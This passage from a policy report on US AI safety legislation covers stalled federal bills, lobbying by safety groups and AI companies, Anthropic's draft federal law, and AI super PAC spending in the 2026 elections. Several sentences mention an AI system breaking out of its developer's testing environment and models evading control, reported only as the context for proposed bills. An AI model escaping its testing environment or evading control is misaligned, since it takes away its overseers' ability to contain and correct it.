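| Voted on by a full chamber | 0 | 0 |

The second column makes the incidents look more influential than they were. The FRONTIER Act was a revision of the June draft, and its sponsors introduced it only days after the break-in became public. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have federal experts write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, is more clearly a response to an incident, because its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced it. AI bills rarely pass. In June, the selective list in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) contained one enacted law, the TAKE IT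 DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

The incidents did give supporters of existing bills a new argument. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, had presented the June draft mainly as a way to avoid 50 different state laws. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), she instead pointed out that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

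A bigger surge of pressure on Congress came in September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone and several industry leaders called for slower development. On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a planned recess and vote on AI safeguards. Johnson had already said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and the House went into recess for six weeks.

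In Kingdon's terms, the incidents opened a window for setting the agenda but not for making a decision. Several proposals were ready, but the people who controlled the calendar and the veto didn't want to act, and supporters still disagreed about state laws.

### Which obstacle matters most?

Committee jurisdiction slowed the bills but probably didn't determine whether they passed. The Energy and Commerce Committee could have held a hearing on the FRONTIER Act at any time after July. Some members want to avoid the problem by creating a special AI committee. Hickenlooper proposed one for the Senate, and Lieu privately suggested one for the House. Cruz said that taking AI away from committees like his "makes no sense". Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their authority. Creating a new committee might therefore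 start another fight before it helped pass any bills.

Control of floor time mattered more in the House, where Johnson could decline to schedule a vote, than in the Senate, where Thune controlled the calendar but was helping to write the bill. Thune's negotiators had only about three weeks in Washington before the elections, and they still had to settle how much power to give the government and how far to limit the states.

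Preemption makes bipartisan bills hard to pass. Companies want a federal law largely because it could replace state laws, and state legislators and many safety groups oppose it for the same reason. A strong federal law that limits what states can do might satisfy enough people on both sides, but each side has an incentive to wait if it expects a better deal later. According to Broadband Breakfast, Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum thinks Democrats might hold out for stronger safeguards in 2027 instead of accepting the concessions made in 2026.

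Trump's opposition is the hardest obstacle. In September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and said that existing powers were enough to regulate technology companies. His position could change, since in June he had ordered a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with the government before release. But companies can refuse to take part, and Trump had not indicated that he would sign a law with mandatory duties.

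### What the November elections changed

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is set to become speaker in January, and Democratic senators re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December. Johnson will no longer be able to keep a bill off the House floor, and Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies.

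Schumer's spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation" on AI, and Democrats have a stronger reason to deliver it than they did in 2023. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. That figure covers both subjects, though, and a voter angry about electricity bills may not care much about catastrophic risk. In November, Moran and two House Democrats launched an AI safety caucus that plans to help write bills, and it soon had more than two dozen members.

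But the majorities aren't large enough to pass a law without Republican votes. If every Democrat supports a bill and all members vote, the numbers of Republican votes needed are as follows.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

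Winning over four Republican senators is realistic, since Hawley already has a bill and Thune and Cruz were negotiating another. Finding 11 senators and 31 House members willing to defy Trump would be much harder. Democrats could instead attach safety rules to a bill that he wants or has to sign. In November, Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding limits on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill, so leaders of both parties were at least willing to use that route for AI policy.

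All the bills from 2025 and 2026 lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. State legislatures may move faster. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and each new state law would give AI companies another reason to press Trump for a federal law.

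## Who drafts, advises on and lobbies over AI safety bills?

Obernolte and Trahan's first draft of a federal AI law ran to 269 pages and covered subjects from model audits to teacher training. A member of the US House can employ only 18 permanent staff, and most of them deal with constituents or cover several subjects at once. State legislators usually have fewer staff, and Utah's legislators meet for only 45 days a year. Legislatures have lawyers who turn a member's ideas into statutory language, but those lawyers don't decide how much computing power makes a model dangerous or what an auditor should check. Legislators get much of their advice on those questions from advocacy groups, trade associations and AI companies, all of which want something from the bill.

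### Lobbying as free staff work

Political scientists used to explain lobbying mainly as trading campaign money for votes or persuading legislators with information. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) pointed out that neither theory explains why lobbyists concentrate on legislators who already agree with them. The evidence that groups buy votes was also mixed. One careful study implied that farm groups had won votes on a 1985 bill by raising their contributions by just $180, which would mean legislators were charging almost nothing for their votes.

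Hall and Deardorff proposed that lobbying is mostly a subsidy. A legislator has to work to influence policy, and she cares about more issues than her office has time for. A group that shares one of her goals gives her research, political intelligence and labour, so she gets more done on that issue without changing her mind about anything. A simplified version of their model shows the effect. Suppose her office has *T* hours, and outsiders add *s* hours of help for every hour that it spends on AI. The work it can complete on AI (*A*) and on everything else (*B*) is then limited by

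$$\frac{A}{1+s}+B=T$$

If a legislator has 40 hours and no help, and works on AI for ten of them, she has 30 left for everything else. If outsiders match her office hour for hour (*s* = 1), those ten hours yield 20 hours of AI work, and she still has 30 left. Or she can keep the AI work at ten hours, do only five of them herself, and have 35 left for housing.

The theory fits SB 1047 and SB 53 well. Wiener was a willing sponsor, and the co-sponsoring organisations provided drafting, witnesses and publicity. After the veto, he described SB 1047 as "crafted by some of the leading AI minds on the planet" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). The theory also explains why groups that give nothing to campaigns still get meetings. It fits the fight over the RAISE Act less well, because the companies that lobbied Hochul wanted her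 to reject or rewrite a bill that both houses had passed. Hall and Deardorff accept that groups sometimes try to change minds, but think the conditions for it are uncommon.

This kind of help can still distort what legislators do. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who later backed SB 1047, used the theory to argue that politics can be corrupt without any bribes. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) relays his argument that legislators arrive in Washington caring about several issues and end up spending more time on the ones that moneyed interests also support. The argument applies to both philanthropists and companies.

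### The safety groups

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the groups that draft and promote stricter AI bills, is the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research non-profit. The non-profit received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

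Encode began in 2020 as a campaign by Sneha Revanur, a high-school student, against the use of risk-scoring algorithms in California's bail system. It brought young activists to the SB 1047 campaign and later hired Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's lawyer, as its general counsel. Economic Security Project Action grew out of a campaign for guaranteed income that another Facebook co-founder, Chris Hughes, helped start. It is more concerned about concentrated corporate power than runaway AI, which probably explains why its California branch wanted a public computing cluster in both of Wiener's bills.

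The Secure AI Project specialises in state legislation and worked on SB 53 and the Illinois bill. Nick Beckstead, one of its founders, used to work at Open Philanthropy. Fathom, which backed California's SB 813, has the narrower aim of getting governments to license independent verification organisations.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), founded by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, works mainly in Washington and often assembles coalitions. In September 2026 it published a letter to Senate leaders backed by 20 organisations. They included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, none of which is mainly an AI safety group. Alex Bores, a sponsor of one state's law, also signed the letter, joining the groups that had supported him in lobbying Congress.

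Outsiders can trace only part of this money. Several of these groups are "social welfare" organisations, a legal form that lets a non-profit lobby heavily and keep its donors' names private. Grants from large foundations are easier to find, because the foundations usually publish them.

### Fellows who work inside Congress

Fellowship programmes place people in legislators' offices, usually for about a year, while an outside organisation pays their salaries. This is almost exactly what Hall and Deardorff meant by a subsidy. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, and TechCongress has sent technologists since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded, places people who specialise in AI and biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

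Companies have paid for fellows too. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported a special group of six AI fellows, whom the scientific association placed in Senate offices. Each office decides whether to accept a fellow and what work to assign, so the funder doesn't control the result. But a fellow may be the only person in the office who understands how a model is trained, which gives the fellow's judgement a lot of weight.

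### The trade associations and investors

Most of the organised opposition to state AI bills has come from trade associations, which let companies oppose a bill without doing so under their own names. TechNet lobbies in many states, including California, Colorado and Illinois. NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, also sues states over internet laws, so legislators have to take its warnings about litigation seriously. The Chamber of Progress, led by a former Google lobbyist, presents the industry's case to Democrats in centre-left terms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) supplies economic estimates, such as its $600 billion figure for the benefits of preemption.

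Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener about SB 1047 under its own name, but it also backs the American Innovators Network, which speaks for start-ups. This is useful because a legislator may care more about a small local company than about a Californian investor. State records that Transformer examined show that one of the network's New York contracts, with the lobbying firm J Strategies, promised "hyperlocal activation services", including online petitions and recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". Some of the network's Facebook advertisements gave viewers a ready-made letter to send to the governor. Whoever received these letters might not have known that a trade group had paid for the campaign.

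### What the companies disclose

AI developers started lobbying in Washington recently and have expanded their efforts fast. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023 (Washington Examiner, *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*). In the first quarter of 2026, it spent $1.6 million and OpenAI spent $1 million (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). By the end of June, Anthropic had spent more than in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Both companies still spend much less than Meta, which spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

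The next table gives the third-quarter figures and some of the subjects each company listed, from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

| Company | July–September 2026 | Some of the subjects listed |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | $3.1 million | Tariffs, app-store age checks, chip manufacturing |
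| Nvidia | $2.15 million | Export controls, competition policy, quantum computing |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | AI rules in the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls, data-centre electricity costs |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | Copyright, cybersecurity tests of frontier models, safety oversight, antitrust protection for sharing information |

These totals are a poor measure of lobbying over AI safety. Each company reports a single sum covering all the subjects it lobbied on, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI spent on safety oversight and how much on copyright. The totals also aren't strictly comparable. Infobae notes that Nvidia used a definition from the tax code, which also counts lobbying of state governments, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the narrower one in the federal lobbying law.

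*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but their filings in the table add up to $5.79 million. POGO may have also counted the fees reported by outside lobbying firms, which a company's own total normally includes already. That is likelier than Infobae's explanation, different accounting methods, which would make the companies hard to compare but wouldn't change the sum.

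Counts of lobbyists, by contrast, include too much. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that more than 3,500 people lobbied on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. But the count includes anyone who reported an AI issue even once, whichever side they were on. Public Citizen campaigns against limits on state AI laws, so it has a reason to emphasise the industry's reach.

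Much lobbying activity never appears in federal reports. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) lists polling, public relations, paid grassroots campaigns and strategic advice from former members of Congress as largely exempt from disclosure.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Companies also write bills themselves. On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its draft of a federal safety law. The company confirmed this and said the draft turned the *Advanced AI Framework* it had published in June into legal text.

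Anthropic's proposed framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, report on new models, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents. Evaluators registered with the department would regularly examine each company. The company could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

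The draft is much more cautious about letting the government stop a model. The table compares it with the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July.

| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | The commerce secretary, with court review later | A federal judge in Washington, DC, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Grounds | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control |
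| Other federal officials | Can't restrict a model on these grounds | Can't suspend its development, release or internal use |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours, or 24 for an imminent threat to life | 15 days in the June framework |
| State rules overridden | New duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports | Rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |

Suppose an evaluator concludes on a Monday that a model could help terrorists make a pathogen. If the evaluator considers the risk imminent, it has until Thursday to tell the Commerce Department, which then has to convince a judge to issue an order. If the evidence shows only that someone might misuse the model within a year or two, the department probably couldn't get one, even though that may be the best time to act.

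The bar on other agencies would directly benefit Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from Pentagon work in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Under the draft, an official could no longer do this without going through the Commerce Department and a court. A rule that stops a government from punishing a company it dislikes is reasonable in itself, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had included something similar. But requiring a judge's approval beforehand could delay action by days in a real emergency.

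The draft would override the central duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Anthropic had supported or helped to shape. In June, the company said that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". In the same document, it said that Congress could override state law in narrow areas if it passed a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures (Anthropic, 2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says that the draft contradicts the statement about state authority, but that statement was conditional, so the draft doesn't contradict it.

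It is more doubtful that the draft passes that test. The framework suggested letting an agency seek remedies when an evaluation found a "significant" risk of catastrophe, or when the evaluator lacked time, access or independence. As reported, the draft lets the government halt a model only when the danger is imminent. The framework also suggested pooled funding and random assignment of evaluators to stop companies from choosing lenient ones, but press accounts of the draft mention neither. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI calls the proposal "pretty reasonable" and better than anything other developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

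### Did safety philanthropy buy the agenda?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics quoted in the article thought these fellows would steer legislators towards speculative disasters and away from existing harms such as discrimination. They also suspected that strict licensing would help the leading developers, which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

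Opponents of SB 1047 made a similar accusation against Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security tools and might have profited from compulsory audits. He gave up his shares in July 2024, which dealt with the conflict of interest, but opponents had already used it against the bill.

Without the money, fewer people would have been able to draft a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, and fewer congressional staff would have taken the subject seriously. If Lessig's argument applies here, the money changed which issues legislators had time for.

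It is still too strong to say that donors bought these bills, because the bills' supporters didn't share one donor or one set of beliefs. Economic Security Project Action has its own history and priorities, and the Future of Life Institute got most of its money from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin. Rodriguez and Maroney, who cared more about discrimination, got help from a different network that included Workday. The donors' side also lost a good deal, including SB 1047 and the audits in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Philanthropy probably explains why texts on catastrophic risk were ready early, but not why majorities of legislators voted for them or why polls showed such broad public support.

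### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected that another donor, Elon Musk, was funding some of its critics. In 2025 Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from converting into a more conventional company, and Encode had filed a brief opposing the conversion. OpenAI used the lawsuit to send subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven non-profits, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and a small watchdog called the Midas Project.

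Calvin said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home one evening in August, while he was working on SB 53, with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked him for a list of every journalist and congressional office he had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

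Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to involve itself in the lawsuit and that the company wanted to know who was funding such groups. It was fair to ask whether Musk, who owned a competing AI company, was paying for the campaign against the conversion. Calvin said Musk was not funding Encode. But answering a question about funding doesn't require messages between an advocate and the legislators writing a bill that would regulate OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, then the company's head of mission alignment, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

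There is no good evidence that the subpoenas affected SB 53, which Newsom signed before most people had heard of them. They may have had more effect on the groups that received them. OpenAI can easily afford to send a subpoena, but a non-profit with a handful of staff has to find a lawyer and may hesitate to criticise the company again.

### Do the big developers write rules that suit themselves?

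In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or part of it, gets the rules written for its own benefit. The classic way is to support rules that large companies can afford to comply with and small rivals can't.

The frontier laws do little to burden large developers' smaller rivals, because their $500 million revenue threshold spares start-ups most of the duties. The large companies also haven't acted as a bloc. They split over SB 1047, and POGO also acknowledges that some companies want more oversight.

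There is more evidence for another version of the charge, that developers accept modest duties in return for protection from stricter ones. Henshall (2024) reported in TIME that many companies that welcomed regulation in public argued for voluntary or permissive rules in private meetings. Anthropic's late endorsement of SB 53 and Lehane's "reverse federalism" fit the pattern. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined OpenAI's June 2026 federal blueprint clause by clause and found it more specific about overriding state laws than about which models to cover or who would assess them.

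A self-interested proposal can still be good. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois audits, which cost them money. Developers also know things that legislators need to know, such as how long it takes to investigate an incident. It is sensible to judge a company's proposal by comparing what the company offers with what it gets in return. Anthropic's draft is mixed by this test, because the company offers evaluations that federal law doesn't yet require but asks for limits on both the states and the federal government.

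The ability to hold up a bill is a more worrying form of influence. Semafor reported in September 2026 that developers and advocacy groups were commenting on the unpublished Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar. In late October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. The report rests on unnamed sources, and the senators had other reasons to wait, with elections days away. But if the report is right, a company that was asking for regulation helped delay a bill that might have been stricter than its own.

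### What research can show about influence

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the most thorough study of federal lobbying, found that the side with more money, lobbyists or campaign donations did only slightly better than the other. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed 98 issues for four years, starting in 1999. They chose the issues by a method close to random sampling, so that obscure disputes could be included as well as famous ones. On about 60 percent of the issues, policy didn't change at all.

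Baumgartner and his colleagues gave two main reasons. Most issues have rich and poor groups on both sides, which evens out the resources. Defenders of existing policy also have a large advantage, because their opponents need to win at every stage. But existing policy reflects earlier lobbying, so wealthy groups may have won before the study began.

AI policy since 2024 fits this pattern fairly well. Opponents of a federal safety law have been defending the status quo, and Congress has not passed one. When technology companies tried to change the status quo by blocking state laws, they lost 99–1 in the Senate. The main exceptions are in the states, where supporters of new laws have won several times. The study covered only federal policy, and lawmaking may work differently in a state with one dominant party and a short session.

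There is much less research on AI lobbying in particular. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers considered, and 13 described ordinary advocacy. These are informed opinions about how influence works, so they can't show how often it succeeds. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 for assumptions about AI that favour the industry. If senators accept such assumptions before anyone drafts a bill, later amendments won't reveal that they did. But a senator may also hold the same assumption for reasons other than industry influence.

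Federal lobbying reports list the bills a group worked on but usually not whether it supported or opposed them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, used AI to infer those positions from the reports and released the results as a dataset. Researchers could use data like these to compare similar bills that faced different opponents, though even a reliable list of positions wouldn't show who persuaded whom.

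### Why a changed clause doesn't prove who changed it

The usual argument that a company influenced a bill, that it asked for a change and the change then happened, is weak evidence when several people wanted the same thing. NPR Illinois names four parties that requested the May 2026 amendments to SB 315, so readers of the amended bill can't tell which of them secured a particular clause. A sponsor may also make a change before anyone asks, because she expects trouble in the next committee.

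Similar wording can also mislead readers about who influenced a bill. In 2025 Dean Ball, who had recently left a White House job on AI policy, published a model bill in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. It combined transparency duties for frontier developers with a three-year pause on certain state AI laws. The following June, Obernolte and Trahan's draft also combined transparency duties with a three-year limit on state laws. They may have borrowed the idea from Ball, but they may equally have wanted something much shorter than the ten-year ban the Senate had rejected, and three years is an obvious choice.

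Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a declared lobbying expense doesn't show that a company got what it wanted, and that listing a subject doesn't show which clauses the company supported.

Documents and admissions are much better evidence. The strongest example is still Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047, because the company made its request in writing before the amendments and Wiener acknowledged it afterwards. No similar public letter explains the cuts to SB 53 in September 2025.

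## Does sponsoring an AI safety bill help or hurt a lawmaker at the polls?

Super PACs can threaten the career of a lawmaker who sponsors an AI safety bill. In 2026, two rival networks of super PACs spent more than $100 million on American elections, mostly on races for Congress. Several sponsors of AI safety bills ran for higher office that year. Alex Bores lost a primary for the US House, while Scott Wiener, Colorado's Manny Rutinel and Utah's Doug Fiefia won their races. These results don't suggest that sponsoring such a bill ruins a career, but four candidates are too few to settle the question, and each race had other explanations.

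### The two networks and the crypto model

Both networks followed the cryptocurrency industry's model. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes this as building a huge reserve, using it to punish candidates who want stricter rules, and giving money to potential allies in both parties. The Intercept (2024) reports that crypto companies and investors raised more than $197 million for the 2024 elections. Fairshake, their main super PAC, spent over $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and often criticised crypto. Fairshake quickly took credit for Brown's defeat, though he might have lost anyway because Ohio is strongly Republican.

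Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to do the same for AI. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had been Fairshake's spokesman, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Leading the Future has an arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

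Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Its co-founders include Brad Carson, who also founded Americans for Responsible Innovation. Public First, too, has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, and a non-profit called Public First Action. It is only partly right to call the network Anthropic's super PAC, as many news reports do. Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million in February 2026 on condition that none of it was spent on elections. The condition has limited effect because the non-profit can use Anthropic's money for public education and keep more of its other donations for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million of his own.

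The networks disagree mainly about preemption. Leading the Future wants one national law that overrides state laws. Public First also wants a federal law, but it wants states to keep their powers until the federal rules are strong enough. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website, both accept some regulation and agree on parts of it, such as protecting children online.

Voters often couldn't tell that AI money had paid for an ad. In Texas, The Texas Tribune (2026) found the committees running ads that never mentioned AI. Super PACs on both sides have reason to do this, because they want to elect their candidates and can use whatever subject works best. A win for a network's candidate is therefore weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

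### The primary in New York's 12th district

Bores ran for the Manhattan House seat of Jerrold Nadler, who was retiring. Democrats outnumber Republicans there by seven to one, so the Democratic primary in June effectively chose the next member. In November 2025, a month before Governor Hochul signed Bores's RAISE Act, Leading the Future said it would target him. One early ad attacked his views on AI regulation, according to NOTUS. Others attacked his past job at Palantir and the donations he had received from its employees, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's backers.

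The attacks brought Bores far more money than Leading the Future spent against him. Press totals for the race vary, partly because some reporters used the groups' own figures. Sledge's analysis of Federal Election Commission records puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.1 million leaves $13.2 million for Public First, the same amount that Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives for Jobs and Democracy PAC. The other amounts below come from Transformer and Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*, a database of the committees' reported spending.

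| Group | Main backers | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First | For Bores | $13.2 million |
| You Can Push Back | Crypto billionaire Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people linked to AI safety groups | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | Describes itself as workers and activists | For Bores | At least $0.3 million |
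| Leading the Future | Technology investors and executives | Against Bores | $8.1 million |

Spending for Bores came to about $19.3 million, 2.4 times what Leading the Future spent against him. Later reports put Public First's share at $15 million, which would widen the gap. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow State Assembly member, by about 39 percent to 35 percent.

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and promised to support a national pause on building data centres. People who worried about AI could comfortably vote for either man, so his win doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation. In his victory speech, he told both AI camps that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you", Our Town Downtown reported.

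Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Nadler and been Hochul's policy director, and both endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million into helping him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

Polls don't show that the attack ads caused Bores to lose. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind. Every poll in May put the gap at four points or less, and some had him ahead. But the April poll is a poor baseline because the first ad had appeared the year before. The only figures from before the campaign against him come from Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on election results.

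| Chance of winning, according to Kalshi | November 2025 | Day before the primary |
|---|---|---|
| Lasher | 61% | 68% |
| Bores | 10% | 31% |
| Everyone else | 29% | 1% |

As the other candidates lost support, Bores gained three times as much of it as Lasher did. This fits a theory some observers put to Transformer, that the attacks made a little-known assemblyman famous. But he might have risen anyway as the main alternative to the favourite. It's also hard to separate the effects of the two sides' spending. Most of the money for Bores arrived late, and from 15 June the database lists dozens of payments for him and only one against him, a mailing that cost $70,738. Bores lost by four points, a margin small enough that the attack ads could have decided the result, but without $19 million of help he might have lost by much more.

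Leading the Future didn't celebrate. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the network's leaders "know they were not responsible for it", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The race also cost the network money. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that after OpenAI employees objected, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, about three times what Leading the Future had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again.

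### Wiener's election in San Francisco

Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's House seat in November, although Pelosi had endorsed his opponent and fellow Democrat, San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan. KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* reported him ahead 55 percent to 44 with about 57 percent of the vote counted. Chan conceded at that point but expected the gap to shrink.

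Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. That is less than a quarter of what it spent on Bores. Some wealthy technology executives also backed Wiener, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*, so he kept some of the industry's support despite his two bills regulating it.

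AI was a fairly small part of the campaign. Wiener ran mostly on housing, public transport, the cost of living and opposition to President Trump, and his supporters pointed to the more than 100 laws he had sponsored. He did propose taxing companies on profits they made by replacing workers with AI. A chatbot that his campaign put up in August to parody Chan may have got more attention. Many people condemned it as racist and sexist, and he apologised and took it down.

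Pelosi had criticised SB 1047 in 2024, but there's no sign that she chose Chan because of the bill. She praised Chan's experience as a working mother and immigrant, and said she wanted to help elect women. Wiener's win is good evidence that a prominent sponsor of AI safety bills can still win an election, but it doesn't show whether the bills won him any votes.

### Other sponsors and the win–loss record

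Rutinel is a better example of a candidate whose AI record may have helped. NDTV Profit describes him as an architect of Colorado's AI law, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that he made his work on AI laws central to his campaign. He beat the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that You Can Push Back spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary and Public First spent $600,000 opposing Evans. But Democrats took dozens of Republican seats in the same election, so Rutinel might have won without mentioning AI.

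Fiefia, a state representative whose Utah bill stalled under White House pressure, ran for the state Senate. He used the pressure in his campaign, attacking AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, and said he would keep working on AI policy. Axios reported in June that he had won, which must have been the Republican primary. That is a more relevant test than the general election, and the result suggests that Republican voters in one part of Utah didn't punish him for defying the administration on AI.

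The networks backed dozens of other candidates, many with no record on the subject. The table shows NDTV Profit's counts for the AI groups from shortly after the election. For comparison, it also includes Fairshake's record from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

| Group and type of race | Won | Lost | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, all | 41 | 5 | 2 |
| Public First, all | 10 | 7 | 0 |
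| Fairshake, candidate already favoured | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairshake, competitive | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Leading the Future looks much more successful than Public First mostly because it chose safer candidates, which White calls a "back the winners" strategy. A group that supports 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 percent chance can expect about 43 wins out of 48, even if its money changes nothing. That is slightly better than Leading the Future did.

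The network's biggest gamble in a general election failed. Committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Two Republican House candidates, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, won primaries with the network's help and then lost in November. But Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, kept his seat after the network spent over $300,000 on him in the primaries.

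Public First's record was mixed too. It spent more than $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who helps lead her party's House commission on AI, and she narrowly won her primary. In Alabama it spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary, but he lost the general election. By its own count, the group spent over $63 million overall, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future.

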